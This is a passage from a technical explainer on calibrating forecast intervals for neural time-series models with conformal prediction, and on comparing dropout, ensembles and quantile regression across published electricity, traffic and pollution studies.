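which is low if the forecasts with low uncertainty also have small errors. Hu and colleagues rescale it so that 0% means a perfect ranking and 100% a random one. "Coverage" here means the share of forecasts kept, which has nothing to do with how many outcomes fall inside their intervals. The error is the mean absolute error divided by the typical change from one season to the next in the series' past, for example from one day to the same hour of the next.

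SGA scored 55% on average, ranging from 45% to 62% across models. The average width of the 80% intervals over all steps scored 95%, barely better than random. Eight methods adapted from language models did little better than the interval widths.

The intervals may still have had good coverage, because intervals of constant width can cover exactly 80% of outcomes without indicating which forecasts will have large errors. The comparison may also favour SGA because SGA's threshold for merging slices is proportional to the same seasonal change that scales the errors. Removing the merging step made SGA much worse, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Also, if the interval widths were in the original units, a large region would have wide intervals even when its scaled errors were small.

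The sampled paths may also fail to give good intervals. For quantile models, Hu and colleagues drew one random quantile level between 10% and 90% and used it for eight consecutive steps before feeding the values back into the model. All the steps in a block therefore share the same quantile level, and no path enters the top or bottom 10% of the predicted distribution. Even if the predicted quantiles were exactly right, 90% intervals from these paths would cover only 72% of outcomes in the first eight steps.

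Hu and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have lower uncertainty scores and smaller errors. Uncertainty should fall when errors shrink, but a ranking measure can't show whether it fell by the right amount. Checking that would require measuring the coverage of the models' intervals.

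## Recalibrating intervals on held-out errors

When intervals cover too few outcomes, a developer can widen them by an amount calculated from errors on data that the network never trained on. Conformal prediction is a general procedure for doing this that works with quantile heads, ensembles and dropout networks. Its basic guarantee requires past and future errors to be interchangeable. Time series usually violate that condition, so many versions for forecasting keep adjusting the width as new outcomes arrive.

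### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train the network on the training period.
2. Forecast the $n$ outcomes of a separate calibration set and compute a score for each. The basic score is the absolute error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $c$.
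4. For each new input, issue the interval $\hat{y} \pm c$.

Suppose the calibration set contains 19 evenings, with errors of 40, 70, 90, 110, 130, 160, 180, 210, 230, 260, 290, 320, 350, 390, 430, 480, 540, 620 and 850 megawatts. For a 90% interval, $k$ = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 620 megawatts. A forecast of 15,000 megawatts therefore has an interval of 14,380 to 15,620 megawatts.

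Suppose the 19 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It falls within the margin if it is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, though a poor forecaster gets a larger $c$ and therefore wider intervals.

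The guarantee requires a minimum number of scores for the interval to be finite. With eight scores, $k$ would be 9, so only an infinite interval would meet the 90% target. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 scores. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With independent errors, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for 19 scores and about 1 point for 1,000.

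### Why time series break exchangeability

Forecast errors usually aren't exchangeable, as independent errors from a single distribution would be, because successive errors are correlated and their typical size changes. If a developer calibrates in spring, when errors have a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, the 90% margin is about 493 megawatts. If the standard deviation rises to 400 megawatts in summer, that margin covers only 78% of outcomes.

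Forecast errors persist from one hour to the next, so a margin based on neighbouring hours is less precise than one based on the same number of independent errors, even if the error distribution never changes. The same applies to measured coverage. Calibrating on a whole year helps with both persistence and changes in the error distribution, but it produces a single margin for all seasons.

### One correction for a quantile head

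A constant margin around the median would discard the varying widths that a quantile head has learned. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Yaniv Romano and co-authors introduced in 2019, keeps them. Its score is the signed distance from the predicted interval:

$$E_i = \max\big\{\hat{q}_{lo}(x_i) - y_i,\;\; y_i - \hat{q}_{hi}(x_i)\big\}$$

The score is positive for an outcome outside the interval and negative for one inside. If the head predicts 14,500 to 15,500 megawatts, an outcome of 15,560 scores 60 and an outcome of 15,300 scores −200. The developer takes the $k$-th smallest score $c$ as before and issues

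$$\big[\hat{q}_{lo}(x) - c,\;\; \hat{q}_{hi}(x) + c\big]$$

With $c = 60$, the interval becomes 14,440 to 15,560. If the head's intervals were too wide, $c$ is negative and they shrink.

This corrects the under-coverage that Bai and colleagues found, but only on average. If the head's bounds are 50 megawatts too tight at 3 a.m. and 150 too tight at 6 p.m., a single correction between those values makes the night intervals too wide and leaves the evening ones too narrow. A separate correction for each hour would fix this, but each would be estimated from far fewer scores.

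### A local scale from ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout networks supply a mean $\mu_*(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_*(x)$. The natural score divides each error by the predicted standard deviation:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu_*(x_i)|}{\sigma_*(x_i)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \mu_*(x) \pm c\,\sigma_*(x)$$

If the errors are normal and the predicted standard deviations are correct, $c$ is close to 1.645. A value of 2.5 would mean the predicted standard deviations were about a third too small. Dewolf and colleagues, who worked with independent data, recommend conformal prediction as a general calibration step for methods that do badly without calibration.

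Rescaling can't correct the relative widths of the intervals. For example, if a developer forgets the noise term in a dropout network, the noise might have a standard deviation of 5 megawatts in every hour, while the passes have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts in half the hours and 1 in the rest. The correct intervals would be almost equally wide, with total standard deviations of 5.4 and 5.1 megawatts, but scaling by the passes alone makes the intervals twice as wide in the hours when the passes vary more. After calibration, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 99% in those hours and 81% in the rest.

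Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) observed something similar on real data in *Think Before You Forecast*. They produced 80 alternative forecasts from one pretrained forecaster by altering its inputs, adjusting its outputs and retrieving similar past episodes. The middle 90% of those forecasts contained only 31.4% of outcomes. Using their spread as the scale in conformal prediction raised coverage to 90.0%, with a mean width of 2.54 standard deviations of the fitting data. A constant margin around the same point forecast covered 89.8%, with a mean width of 2.13. The spread was evidently a poor guide to how large the point forecast's errors would be. The alternatives were all variants of one network without a variance head, so a deep ensemble with variance heads might supply a better scale.

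### EnbPI and EnCQR

Setting aside a calibration set leaves less data for training. EnbPI, a method that Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, avoids this by using a bootstrap ensemble. Each member's resample omits some of the training examples, so for example $i$ the developer can average only the members that did not train on it. This average, $\hat{f}_{-i}(x_i)$, gives an error on unseen data:

$$\varepsilon_i = |y_i - \hat{f}_{-i}(x_i)|$$

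EnbPI's interval is the ensemble's forecast plus or minus the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the latest $T$ errors. After every $s$ forecasts, the newest $s$ errors replace the oldest. EnbPI assumes that the errors keep the same distribution and that their dependence fades with time, rather than that they are exchangeable. It also requires the forecaster to remain reasonably accurate. Its intervals have the same width for all hours between updates.

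Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, combined EnbPI with CQR. Their method, EnCQR, cuts the training period into consecutive blocks and trains one quantile network on each. Windows that straddle two blocks are left out, because they would leak data between networks. For each time step, the networks from the other blocks supply the bounds, and each bound has its own score:

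$$E^{lo}_i = \hat{q}_{lo}(x_i) - y_i, \qquad E^{hi}_i = y_i - \hat{q}_{hi}(x_i)$$

The method lowers the average lower bound by the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the first list and raises the average upper bound by the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the second. Separate corrections help when a head misses mostly on one side. But with a 90% coverage target, this formula allows 10% of outcomes to miss on each side, or 20% in total. Using the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of each list would restore the 90% target.

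Jensen and colleagues tested the methods on eight series of electricity use (five Portuguese customers and three types of Norwegian consumer) and one series each of solar output, wind output and air temperature. The table shows their average results for 90% intervals from LSTM networks, with interval widths divided by the range of the data.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest series | Highest series | Average width |
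|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 81.9% | 61.0% | 92.3% | 0.26 |
| EnbPI | 91.7% | 88.0% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| EnCQR | 90.5% | 88.4% | 94.2% | 0.32 |

EnCQR came close to 90% despite its lenient formula. One likely reason is that it split a year of training data into three blocks, so each network was trained on only about four months. The held-out errors therefore come from seasons that the other networks were not trained on, which makes them larger than the errors of the full ensemble.

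Varying the widths helped most for solar output, where EnCQR's intervals had an average width of 0.35 and EnbPI's 0.63 at similar coverage. EnbPI's intervals were as wide at night, when output is zero, as at midday. For wind, quantile regression already covered 89.4% of outcomes, and EnCQR raised coverage by two percentage points with intervals that were 20% wider.

### Rolling windows

The simplest way to handle changing errors is to calibrate on the most recent $n$ scores, as EnbPI does. A shorter window adapts faster but is less stable because it contains fewer scores.

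With a short window, the interval also widens faster than it narrows. For the last 30 evenings, $k = \lceil 31 \times 0.9 \rceil = 28$, so the margin is the third-largest error. Three stormy evenings are enough to raise the margin, and it stays at that level until one of them leaves the window, about a month later.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, changes the level at which the forecaster reads off the margin. At step $t$, the margin is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores. After each outcome,

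$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The table follows six daily forecasts. The margins come from 999 calibration errors that are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts.

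| Day | $\alpha_t$ | Margin (MW) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 493 | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 576 | hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | 564 | hit |
| 4 | 0.065 | 554 | miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | 698 | miss |
| 6 | −0.025 | infinite | hit |

The interval becomes infinite because no past error is large enough for a level at or below zero. It stays infinite through day 11 because each hit raises the level by only 0.005.

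Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the long-run guarantee:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows because $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. With the settings above, the average miss rate is within 19/$T$ of 10%, which is within 5.2 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts. This bound holds for any data, even if the distribution changes.

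However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Intervals that include every possible value on most days and none on the rest could satisfy it, but they would be useless. With a small $\gamma$, most of a year's 36 or so misses could fall within a few hot weeks. After an abrupt change, the intervals may miss too often until enough new outcomes arrive.

In *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, Huang and Qiu (2025) estimated these temporary deviations by measuring coverage over stretches of 100 steps. With their adaptive method, coverage in a stretch differed from 90% by 5.5 to 10.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and forecaster. If misses were independent and occurred at a constant 10% rate, the average difference would be about 2.4 points.

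Liang and colleagues prevented infinite and empty intervals by keeping $\alpha_t$ between $1/(n+1)$ and 0.5. This removes the guarantee, because $\alpha_t$ can no longer compensate fully for a long run of misses. In their tests, the bounded version with a rolling window still covered 90.2% of outcomes, with a mean width of 2.14 compared with 2.13 for the fixed margin.

### Delayed feedback at longer horizons

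An interval for 24 hours ahead can't count as a hit or a miss until 24 hours later. If a forecaster issues one every hour, 24 intervals are always unscored.

Suppose demand jumps and falls outside all 24 intervals. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the first three misses take $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, and new intervals become infinite. The other 21 misses then lower it to −0.98, so new intervals stay infinite until there have been nearly 200 hits, which takes about eight days. With $\gamma = 0.002$, the same 24 misses lower $\alpha_t$ only to 0.057, which widens Gaussian intervals by about 16%. This avoids the overshoot but may be too small a correction for the jump.

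Huang and Qiu adjust the margin directly instead of the level. A small network reads the features that the forecaster computes just before its output layer and predicts the 90th percentile of the absolute error, $\hat{r}_t$. The interval for horizon $h$ is $\hat{y}_t \pm (\hat{r}_t + a_t)$, with

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_{t-h} - \alpha)$$

Each variable and horizon has its own $a_t$. If neither the errors nor $\hat{r}_t$ exceed $M$, the gap between empirical and nominal coverage after $T$ steps is at most

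$$2\left(\frac{M+\gamma}{\gamma T} + \frac{h+1}{T}\right)$$

The delay adds only the second term, which is small. The first term matters more. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.002$ and errors of up to five standard deviations, the bound drops below 5 points only after about 100,000 steps, or more than 11 years of hourly data. Good coverage over a shorter test is therefore an empirical result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

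Conformal prediction can also calibrate bands for the whole path by using the largest scaled error over the horizon as its score, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues do for sampled paths. Liang and colleagues applied this to the held-out errors of 96-step forecasts, separately for each variable. With a constant scale, the bands contained 88.5% of complete paths. The bands had a mean width of 4.92, more than twice that of intervals with 90% coverage at each step.

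### Tests with three forecasters on 12 datasets

Huang and Qiu compared these methods on weather, road traffic, electricity use, solar output and electrical transformer data. Three recent neural forecasters, iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, took 96 time steps as input and predicted the next 96. For nominal 90% intervals, the table gives the mean, lowest and highest coverage across datasets, with each dataset's coverage averaged over the three forecasters.

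| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, spread of passes only | 34.4% | 22.6% | 53.4% |
| Quantile regression | 84.4% | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| CQR | 89.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| Split conformal, constant margin | 89.6% | 85.3% | 94.3% |
| ACI | 88.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Huang and Qiu's method, no updates | 84.3% | 79.5% | 88.7% |
| Huang and Qiu's method, with updates | 89.0% | 87.3% | 89.8% |

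Coverage of the raw dropout intervals ranged from 19.0% to 59.7% across individual combinations of dataset and forecaster. Low coverage was to be expected, because Huang and Qiu used the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 passes without a noise term.

Quantile regression intervals covered between 75.9% and 90.4% of observed values, and reached 90% in only one of the 36 combinations. Even where overall coverage was good, it could be much lower at individual steps or sensors. On solar output with SOFTS, quantile regression covered 88.5% overall but 72.2% at the worst of the 96 steps. On one of the road-traffic datasets, iTransformer's intervals covered 87.5% overall but 6.5% at the worst sensor.

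CQR and the constant margin brought average coverage close to 90% but left large differences between datasets. The adaptive methods narrowed those differences. ACI's published figures are identical for two of the traffic datasets, probably because of a copying error, but its range would be the same without either dataset.

Switching off the updates in Huang and Qiu's method lowered coverage by 9.8 percentage points on the weather data and by 1.1 to 7.7 points on the other datasets. Updating sometimes had a much larger effect on single series. At the worst sensor in the same traffic dataset, it raised average coverage from 37.5% to 80.5%.

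Huang and Qiu attribute such losses to distribution shift, but this doesn't fit the weather data well. There, split conformal prediction with a constant margin and no updates covered 94.2%, so errors weren't generally larger in the test period than in the calibration period. The network that predicts the error quantiles may instead have overfitted, since Huang and Qiu decided when to stop training it using a random fifth of the validation windows, which overlap almost completely with the rest. If it did overfit, the updates were partly correcting a fault in the error model.

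That model is still useful where the size of the errors is predictable. On solar output, the intervals had a mean width of 1.05, compared with 1.50 when a constant replaced the predicted error quantile. Both versions covered about 90% of observations.

### Gaussian and split conformal intervals in 108 settings

Liang and colleagues also compared split conformal prediction with the textbook alternative, which assumes normally distributed errors and multiplies their root mean square by 1.645 for a 90% interval. They used six pretrained forecasters, six datasets and three random seeds, with forecasts of 96 steps.

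| Method | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Mean width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 84.9% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 2.930 |
| Split conformal | 81.6% | 89.9% | 94.9% | 2.168 |

At the 90% level, both methods have almost the right coverage, but the Gaussian intervals are 35% wider. They cover too much at 80% and too little at 95%, as happens when large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. A few very large errors in a variable inflate its root mean square error and so widen its intervals. The Gaussian intervals were probably far too wide for some variables and too narrow for others. Part of the difference in width may come from the two methods taking their errors from different held-out periods.

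The seeds probably add little evidence, since changing the seed doesn't retrain the pretrained forecasters. The average also hides consistent differences in coverage between datasets. Across all six forecasters, split conformal intervals had coverage of 94.6% to 95.9% on one set of hourly transformer data and 84.8% to 87.3% on another. Because coverage varies so little between forecasters on each dataset, the likely cause is a change in the data between the calibration and test periods, and a better forecaster would not necessarily remove the difference in coverage.

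## Comparing the methods on ordinary test periods

Huang and Qiu's dropout intervals covered far fewer outcomes than their quantile regression intervals. The dropout intervals had no noise term, however, so the gap is weak evidence against dropout itself. Many published comparisons have a similar problem, because the methods differ in more than how they build intervals.

### What to hold fixed

In a fair comparison, every method has the same network design, inputs and training data, and is refitted equally often. Conformal prediction needs errors on held-out data, so a developer who recalibrates one method should keep those data out of training for every method. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* tests several interval methods with the same LSTM on monthly airline passenger numbers, but not with the same amount of training data. The conformal versions keep the last 36 of the 132 available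 months for calibration, so their networks learn from about a quarter less data than the others.

Every method also needs a noise term and enough draws. Even the full range from the lowest to the highest of 25 draws contains a further draw only 24/26 of the time, or 92%, so 25 are too few for a 95% interval. With 100 draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of each end of a 90% interval is still about 21% of the standard deviation.

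Tuning can unintentionally favour one method. An open-ended search may improve dropout more than an ordinary ensemble, which has no dropout rate to tune. Each method should get the same number of training runs for tuning, and settings should be chosen by a proper score on the validation period. After recalibration, a method with good point forecasts can score well even if its original intervals were poor, so results should include coverage, width and a proper score both before and after recalibration.

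The comparison also needs a simple statistical baseline, such as the price at the same hour last week with a margin based on past errors, or a linear regression. If the baseline does as well as the networks, how the networks rank against each other hardly matters.

Finally, the test should cover a long period and several random seeds. *Beyond Point Forecasts* uses one forecast origin per dataset and one seed. Its airline test therefore covers only 12 months, and each month changes coverage by 8 percentage points. Its road-traffic test has 23,112 values from 963 sensors, but all of them come from the same day. The survey's conclusion that no approach dominates is plausible, but chance alone could produce that pattern in such tests.

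To judge whether a difference in scores is more than chance, forecasters often use the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_t$ be method A's score minus method B's for the same day. The test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar{d})}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference. If the methods are equally good, the statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of long tests. Suppose A's average score is 3 points lower over 366 days. Each method's daily score has a standard deviation of 60, mostly because some days are hard for both, but the daily differences have a standard deviation of only 20. The standard error is then $20/\sqrt{366} = 1.05$ and the statistic is −2.9. Treating the two averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.4 and hide the difference. As with coverage, the variance estimate has to allow for persistence from day to day.

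### German electricity prices

Lebedev and colleagues (2025) meet most of these conditions. They forecast all 24 hourly prices of the German day-ahead market at once. Their training data end in November 2022, and their test year starts in December 2023 and covers 366 days (8,784 hours). The 151 inputs are the hourly prices of the last three days and of the same weekday a week earlier, day-ahead forecasts of load and renewable generation, and the day of the week.

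Each network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution for every hour. Ensembles of 5 or 10 networks and dropout networks with 10 or 30 passes mix these distributions with equal weights, so all of them include a noise term. For each type of network, Lebedev and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings and trained three networks per combination. They then repeated the final training and testing ten times.

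The competitors are linear regressions, one for each hour of the day, with a penalty that removes inputs of little use. Lebedev and colleagues refitted these for every test day on four windows of 56 to 1,461 days and averaged the four forecasts. They added intervals in three ways:

- a GARCH model, in which the variance depends on recent errors
- quantile regression with the four forecasts as inputs
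- conformal prediction with a separate margin for each hour of the day

They also recalibrated the networks' point forecasts with the same conformal method. The naive forecast in the table repeats the price from the previous day or week and adds a normal distribution fitted to the validation errors. The results are for 90% intervals, with widths in euros per megawatt-hour. Lebedev and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of the CRPS, so their values are half those given by the earlier formula.

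| Method | Coverage | Mean width | CRPS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 90.4% | 121.8 | 9.63 | 24.9 |
| One network | 81.5% | 58.8 | 6.39 | 17.2 |
| Ten networks | 85.8% | 62.9 | 6.09 | 16.6 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 87.4% | 61.4 | 5.90 | 16.1 |
| One network, conformal | 87.9% | 66.7 | 6.33 | 17.2 |
| Ten networks, conformal | 87.7% | 64.0 | 6.11 | 16.6 |
| Dropout, conformal | 88.2% | 62.9 | 5.94 | 16.1 |
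| Linear, GARCH | 91.7% | 57.1 | 4.66 | 12.7 |
| Linear, quantile regression | 88.6% | 54.1 | 4.67 | 12.7 |
| Linear, conformal | 91.4% | 52.8 | 4.67 | 12.7 |

The single network's intervals missed 18.5% of outcomes, nearly twice the intended 10%. If hits and misses cluster in time as much as they do in the New England demand data, the standard error of coverage is about 1.6 percentage points. Sampling error could then explain the gap between the conformal linear model's 91.4% coverage and the 90% target, but not the single network's 8.5-point shortfall. Overfitting is a likely cause of the shortfall, since the network has about 1.25 million weights and was trained on only about 1,500 days.

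Both the ensemble and dropout raised coverage with only slightly wider intervals. Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble of ten networks, with higher coverage, narrower intervals and a lower CRPS. Its point forecasts also improved, so part of its advantage may come from reducing overfitting, which is what dropout is normally used for.

The conformal rows help to separate the two effects because each interval there depends only on the point forecast and that hour's past errors, not on the network's own variance. The networks then have almost the same coverage, and those with more accurate point forecasts have narrower intervals. The extreme case is an evidential network, which predicts a distribution over the mean and variance in a single pass. Its own 90% intervals covered 13.4% of outcomes. After recalibration they covered 87.7%, with a mean width of 61.6 euros. This was slightly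 narrower than recalibrated dropout's intervals because the evidential network's point forecasts were the most accurate of any network's.

Results varied so much between training runs that a study with one run per method could have ranked the networks in almost any order. Across the ten runs, the single network's coverage had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 for ten networks and 1.9 for dropout. The intervals from five networks had a mean width of 75.1 euros with a standard deviation of 23.8, so a few of those runs must have produced much wider intervals than the rest.

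Diebold–Mariano tests based on the CRPS clearly favour the linear models over the networks, with average statistics between 4.3 and 5.8 and p-values below 0.001. The three linear models are practically tied. Lebedev and colleagues also describe the networks as tied with one another, which may be too cautious for dropout against the single network. They compared each of ten runs with each of ten others and averaged the results. The average statistic was 3.1 in dropout's favour, but the average p-value was 0.07. A few pairs with large p-values can raise that average even if most pairs differ significantly. The evidence for dropout over ten networks is weaker, with an average statistic of 1.7.

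The linear models beat every network, with a CRPS about 21% lower than the best network's. They were refitted daily on prices up to the day before each forecast, while the networks were trained once, on data that were one year old at the start of the test and two years old at the end. About a third of the networks' training period fell in the energy crisis, when prices behaved unusually. Lebedev and colleagues suggest the daily refitting as a possible reason for the result. The comparison shows that a linear model refitted daily can beat a network that takes more compute but is trained only once. It doesn't show how networks refitted every month would perform.

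It also leaves out one of the three main methods, a neural quantile head. The only quantile regression Lebedev and colleagues tested is linear.

A simulation tested whether better intervals earn more money, using a battery that buys and sells electricity at price limits taken from the intervals. At the 90% level, the conformal linear model earned 26,224 euros over the year, dropout 18,346 and the single network 17,891. Perfect knowledge of prices would have earned 32,543. At the 98% level, dropout earned 4,217 euros and the single network 8,491, although dropout had better coverage. The battery trades only if the deal looks profitable at the unfavourable ends of both the buying and selling price intervals, so wider intervals leave fewer trades and can reduce profit even when their coverage is better.

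### Two comparisons from 2021 and 2022

Two older studies, which predate most pretrained forecasters, reach different rankings. In *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression*, Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) forecast hourly air pollution in Beijing and air pressure from a German weather station. They predicted each value from the previous 12, using both an ordinary network and an LSTM, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. The ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout rate was 20%. The table gives their log-likelihood loss, which is twice the usual loss, apart from a constant. Lower is better.

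| Data and network | One network with a variance head | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, ordinary | 5.57 | 1.86 | 4.38 |
| Pollution, LSTM | 8.04 | 1.61 | 8.59 |
| Pressure, ordinary | 2.62 | 1.32 | 3.07 |
| Pressure, LSTM | 6.70 | 1.56 | 10.51 |

The ensemble had the best likelihood in all four cases, and no other method had a lower calibration error. Dropout was worse than a single network in three of the four cases. Dropout still had the most accurate point forecasts in one case, the ordinary network on air pressure.

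Several details of the set-up may have worsened dropout's results. A 20% rate switches off about six of 32 units, which harms a small network much more than a large one. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro left the LSTM layers unchanged, so dropout probably represented only a small part of the model uncertainty in that version. They mention log-likelihood training only for the single network. If the dropout network had no noise term, its poor likelihood partly reflects that omission. They do not report coverage or width at a fixed nominal level, or any repeated runs.

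They also extended the forecasts to 12 hours and checked whether uncertainty and error grew with the horizon, as one would expect. They rated the behaviour over horizons as good in only four of 24 combinations of data, network and method. This is less surprising if the intervals include only the spread between members or passes, because their width then need not grow with the error.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, compared quantile regression with dropout and other methods on three problems:

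- air pollution in Beijing up to 48 hours ahead
- traffic speeds at 207 sensors in Los Angeles up to an hour ahead
- Covid-19 deaths in the 50 US states up to four weeks ahead, where the network corrected the forecasts of an epidemic model

They tested dropout with 50 passes at a 5% rate and a bootstrap of 25 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. They also tested stochastic gradient MCMC, a Bayesian method that adds noise during training so that the weights move through plausible values, and took 25 samples of the weights. Finally, they trained a network directly on the interval score. The table gives interval scores and mean widths for 95% intervals, over all 48 hours for pollution and at the longest horizon for the other two datasets.

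| Method | Pollution: score | Width | Traffic: score | Width | Deaths: score | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 189 | 130 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 455 | 262 |
| Trained on the interval score | 180 | 152 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 429 | 316 |
| Dropout | 881 | 9 | 43.1 | 14.5 | 891 | 68 |
| Bootstrap | 531 | 31 | 38.6 | 11.7 | 1,035 | 44 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 315 | 56 | 30.4 | 18.8 | 852 | 48 |

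The two networks trained on quantiles or intervals perform far better than the other methods on pollution and deaths. They also perform similarly to each other, as expected from the link between the interval score and the pinball loss. But Wu and colleagues did not include a noise term in the dropout intervals. For pollution, these intervals are 9 micrograms per cubic metre wide, while the method's mean absolute error is 26. The bootstrap intervals likewise include only the spread of the 25 forecasts. Much of the ranking therefore reflects whether the intervals include data uncertainty.

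The traffic result is more informative. Dropout and quantile regression have the same mean width on the traffic data, 14.5 miles per hour, but penalties for misses add 28.6 to dropout's score and 11.2 to quantile regression's. Dropout's point forecasts were somewhat worse, with a mean absolute error of 3.70 against 3.19. Its intervals were probably also wide at the wrong times, because disagreement between passes doesn't indicate when traffic itself is erratic, whereas the quantile network learned this from the outcomes.

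Stochastic gradient MCMC had the most accurate point forecasts in all three problems, but its intervals for pollution and deaths were much narrower than quantile regression's and had worse scores. Wu and colleagues recommend quantile regression or training on the interval score when data are plentiful and computing power is limited. Their results support choosing these methods over dropout without a noise term, but don't show how they would compare with dropout that includes one.

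### How Statnett chose

In 2026 Statnett compared ten interval methods for its forecasts of balancing power flows on the cables to Denmark. An automatic system that prevents overloads on the Norwegian grid needs these forecasts because the market sets the flow only after the system has begun its analysis. The system plans for several scenarios drawn from the interval, so if the interval includes impossible flows, the system prepares for overloads that can't happen.

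The test set has about 5,600 quarter-hours from 58 days, and the nominal coverage is 80%. Most methods add an interval to the point forecast of boosted decision trees, which are small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table shows seven of the ten methods, with interval widths in megawatts.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
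| Errors from the last 20 steps | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Conformal, constant margin | 80% | 175 | 300 |
| Conformal, scaled by predicted error | 78% | 155 | 269 |
| Boosted trees with pinball loss | 80% | 151 | 218 |
| The same trees with CQR | 81% | 155 | 218 |
| Bayesian network, normal noise | 80% | 220 | 318 |
| Bayesian network, skewed noise | 76% | 180 | 308 |

Statnett judged the boosted trees trained on the pinball loss clearly the best method. The inputs largely determine how uncertain the flow is. When the cable has no spare capacity in one direction, the flow can't go that way, and when prices on both sides are similar, it could go either way. Flows also cluster at zero and at the capacity limit. Unlike a symmetric margin, trees fitted separately to the 10th and 90th percentiles can follow such lopsided distributions. Recalibration with CQR changed almost nothing because coverage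 was already right, but Statnett sees a case for keeping it as a safeguard.

Cutting the intervals off at the available capacity narrowed them to 147 megawatts and improved the score to 214 without reducing coverage. The capacity limits also make a good baseline. Using them as the interval, with no forecast, gives a score of 304, which is better than that of either Bayesian network.

The Bayesian networks scored poorly partly because their point forecasts were poor, with a mean absolute error of 66 or 67 megawatts against about 49 for the trees. Statnett tried only a few configurations with a single hidden layer of 64 units, and it suspects that averaging over many weights also smoothed away the skew. It tested neither a deep ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout, and its best-scoring method isn't a neural network, so the result is stronger evidence for the pinball loss on this kind of data than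 for any neural method.

### Why the rankings differ

Dropout beat an ensemble on German prices, lost to one in Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's tests, and came last or nearly last in Wu and colleagues' tests. Blørstad and colleagues also found it less accurate than either kind of ensemble on two small series. The missing noise term explains much of Wu and colleagues' result, and perhaps some of Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's. Tuning probably explains part of the remaining difference. Lebedev and colleagues searched dropout rates from 1% to 90% for a network with 1,024 units per layer, while the two older studies each report a single fixed rate.

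The ranking also depends on the score. The log-likelihood penalizes intervals that are much too narrow more heavily than the interval score and the CRPS do, so it favours ensembles whose members disagree. The accuracy of the point forecasts has more influence on the ranking under the other two scores, as was probably the case with the German prices. For the Norwegian cables, most methods shared one point forecast, and Statnett attributes the best method's advantage to intervals that vary with the inputs and can be asymmetric.

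Even with all of this held fixed, which method does better can depend on the amount of data and on chance. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network with dropout and as an ensemble, both with a variance head, on 50 random samples of each training size. They estimated the probability that dropout has the better average CRPS. On the building energy data, this probability was 1.00 with 50 training examples and 0.02 with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble was better at 50 and 100 examples. On the robot-arm data, dropout was better at every size. On the concrete strength data, the probability was 0.45 with 200 examples, so 50 repetitions didn't settle which method was better.

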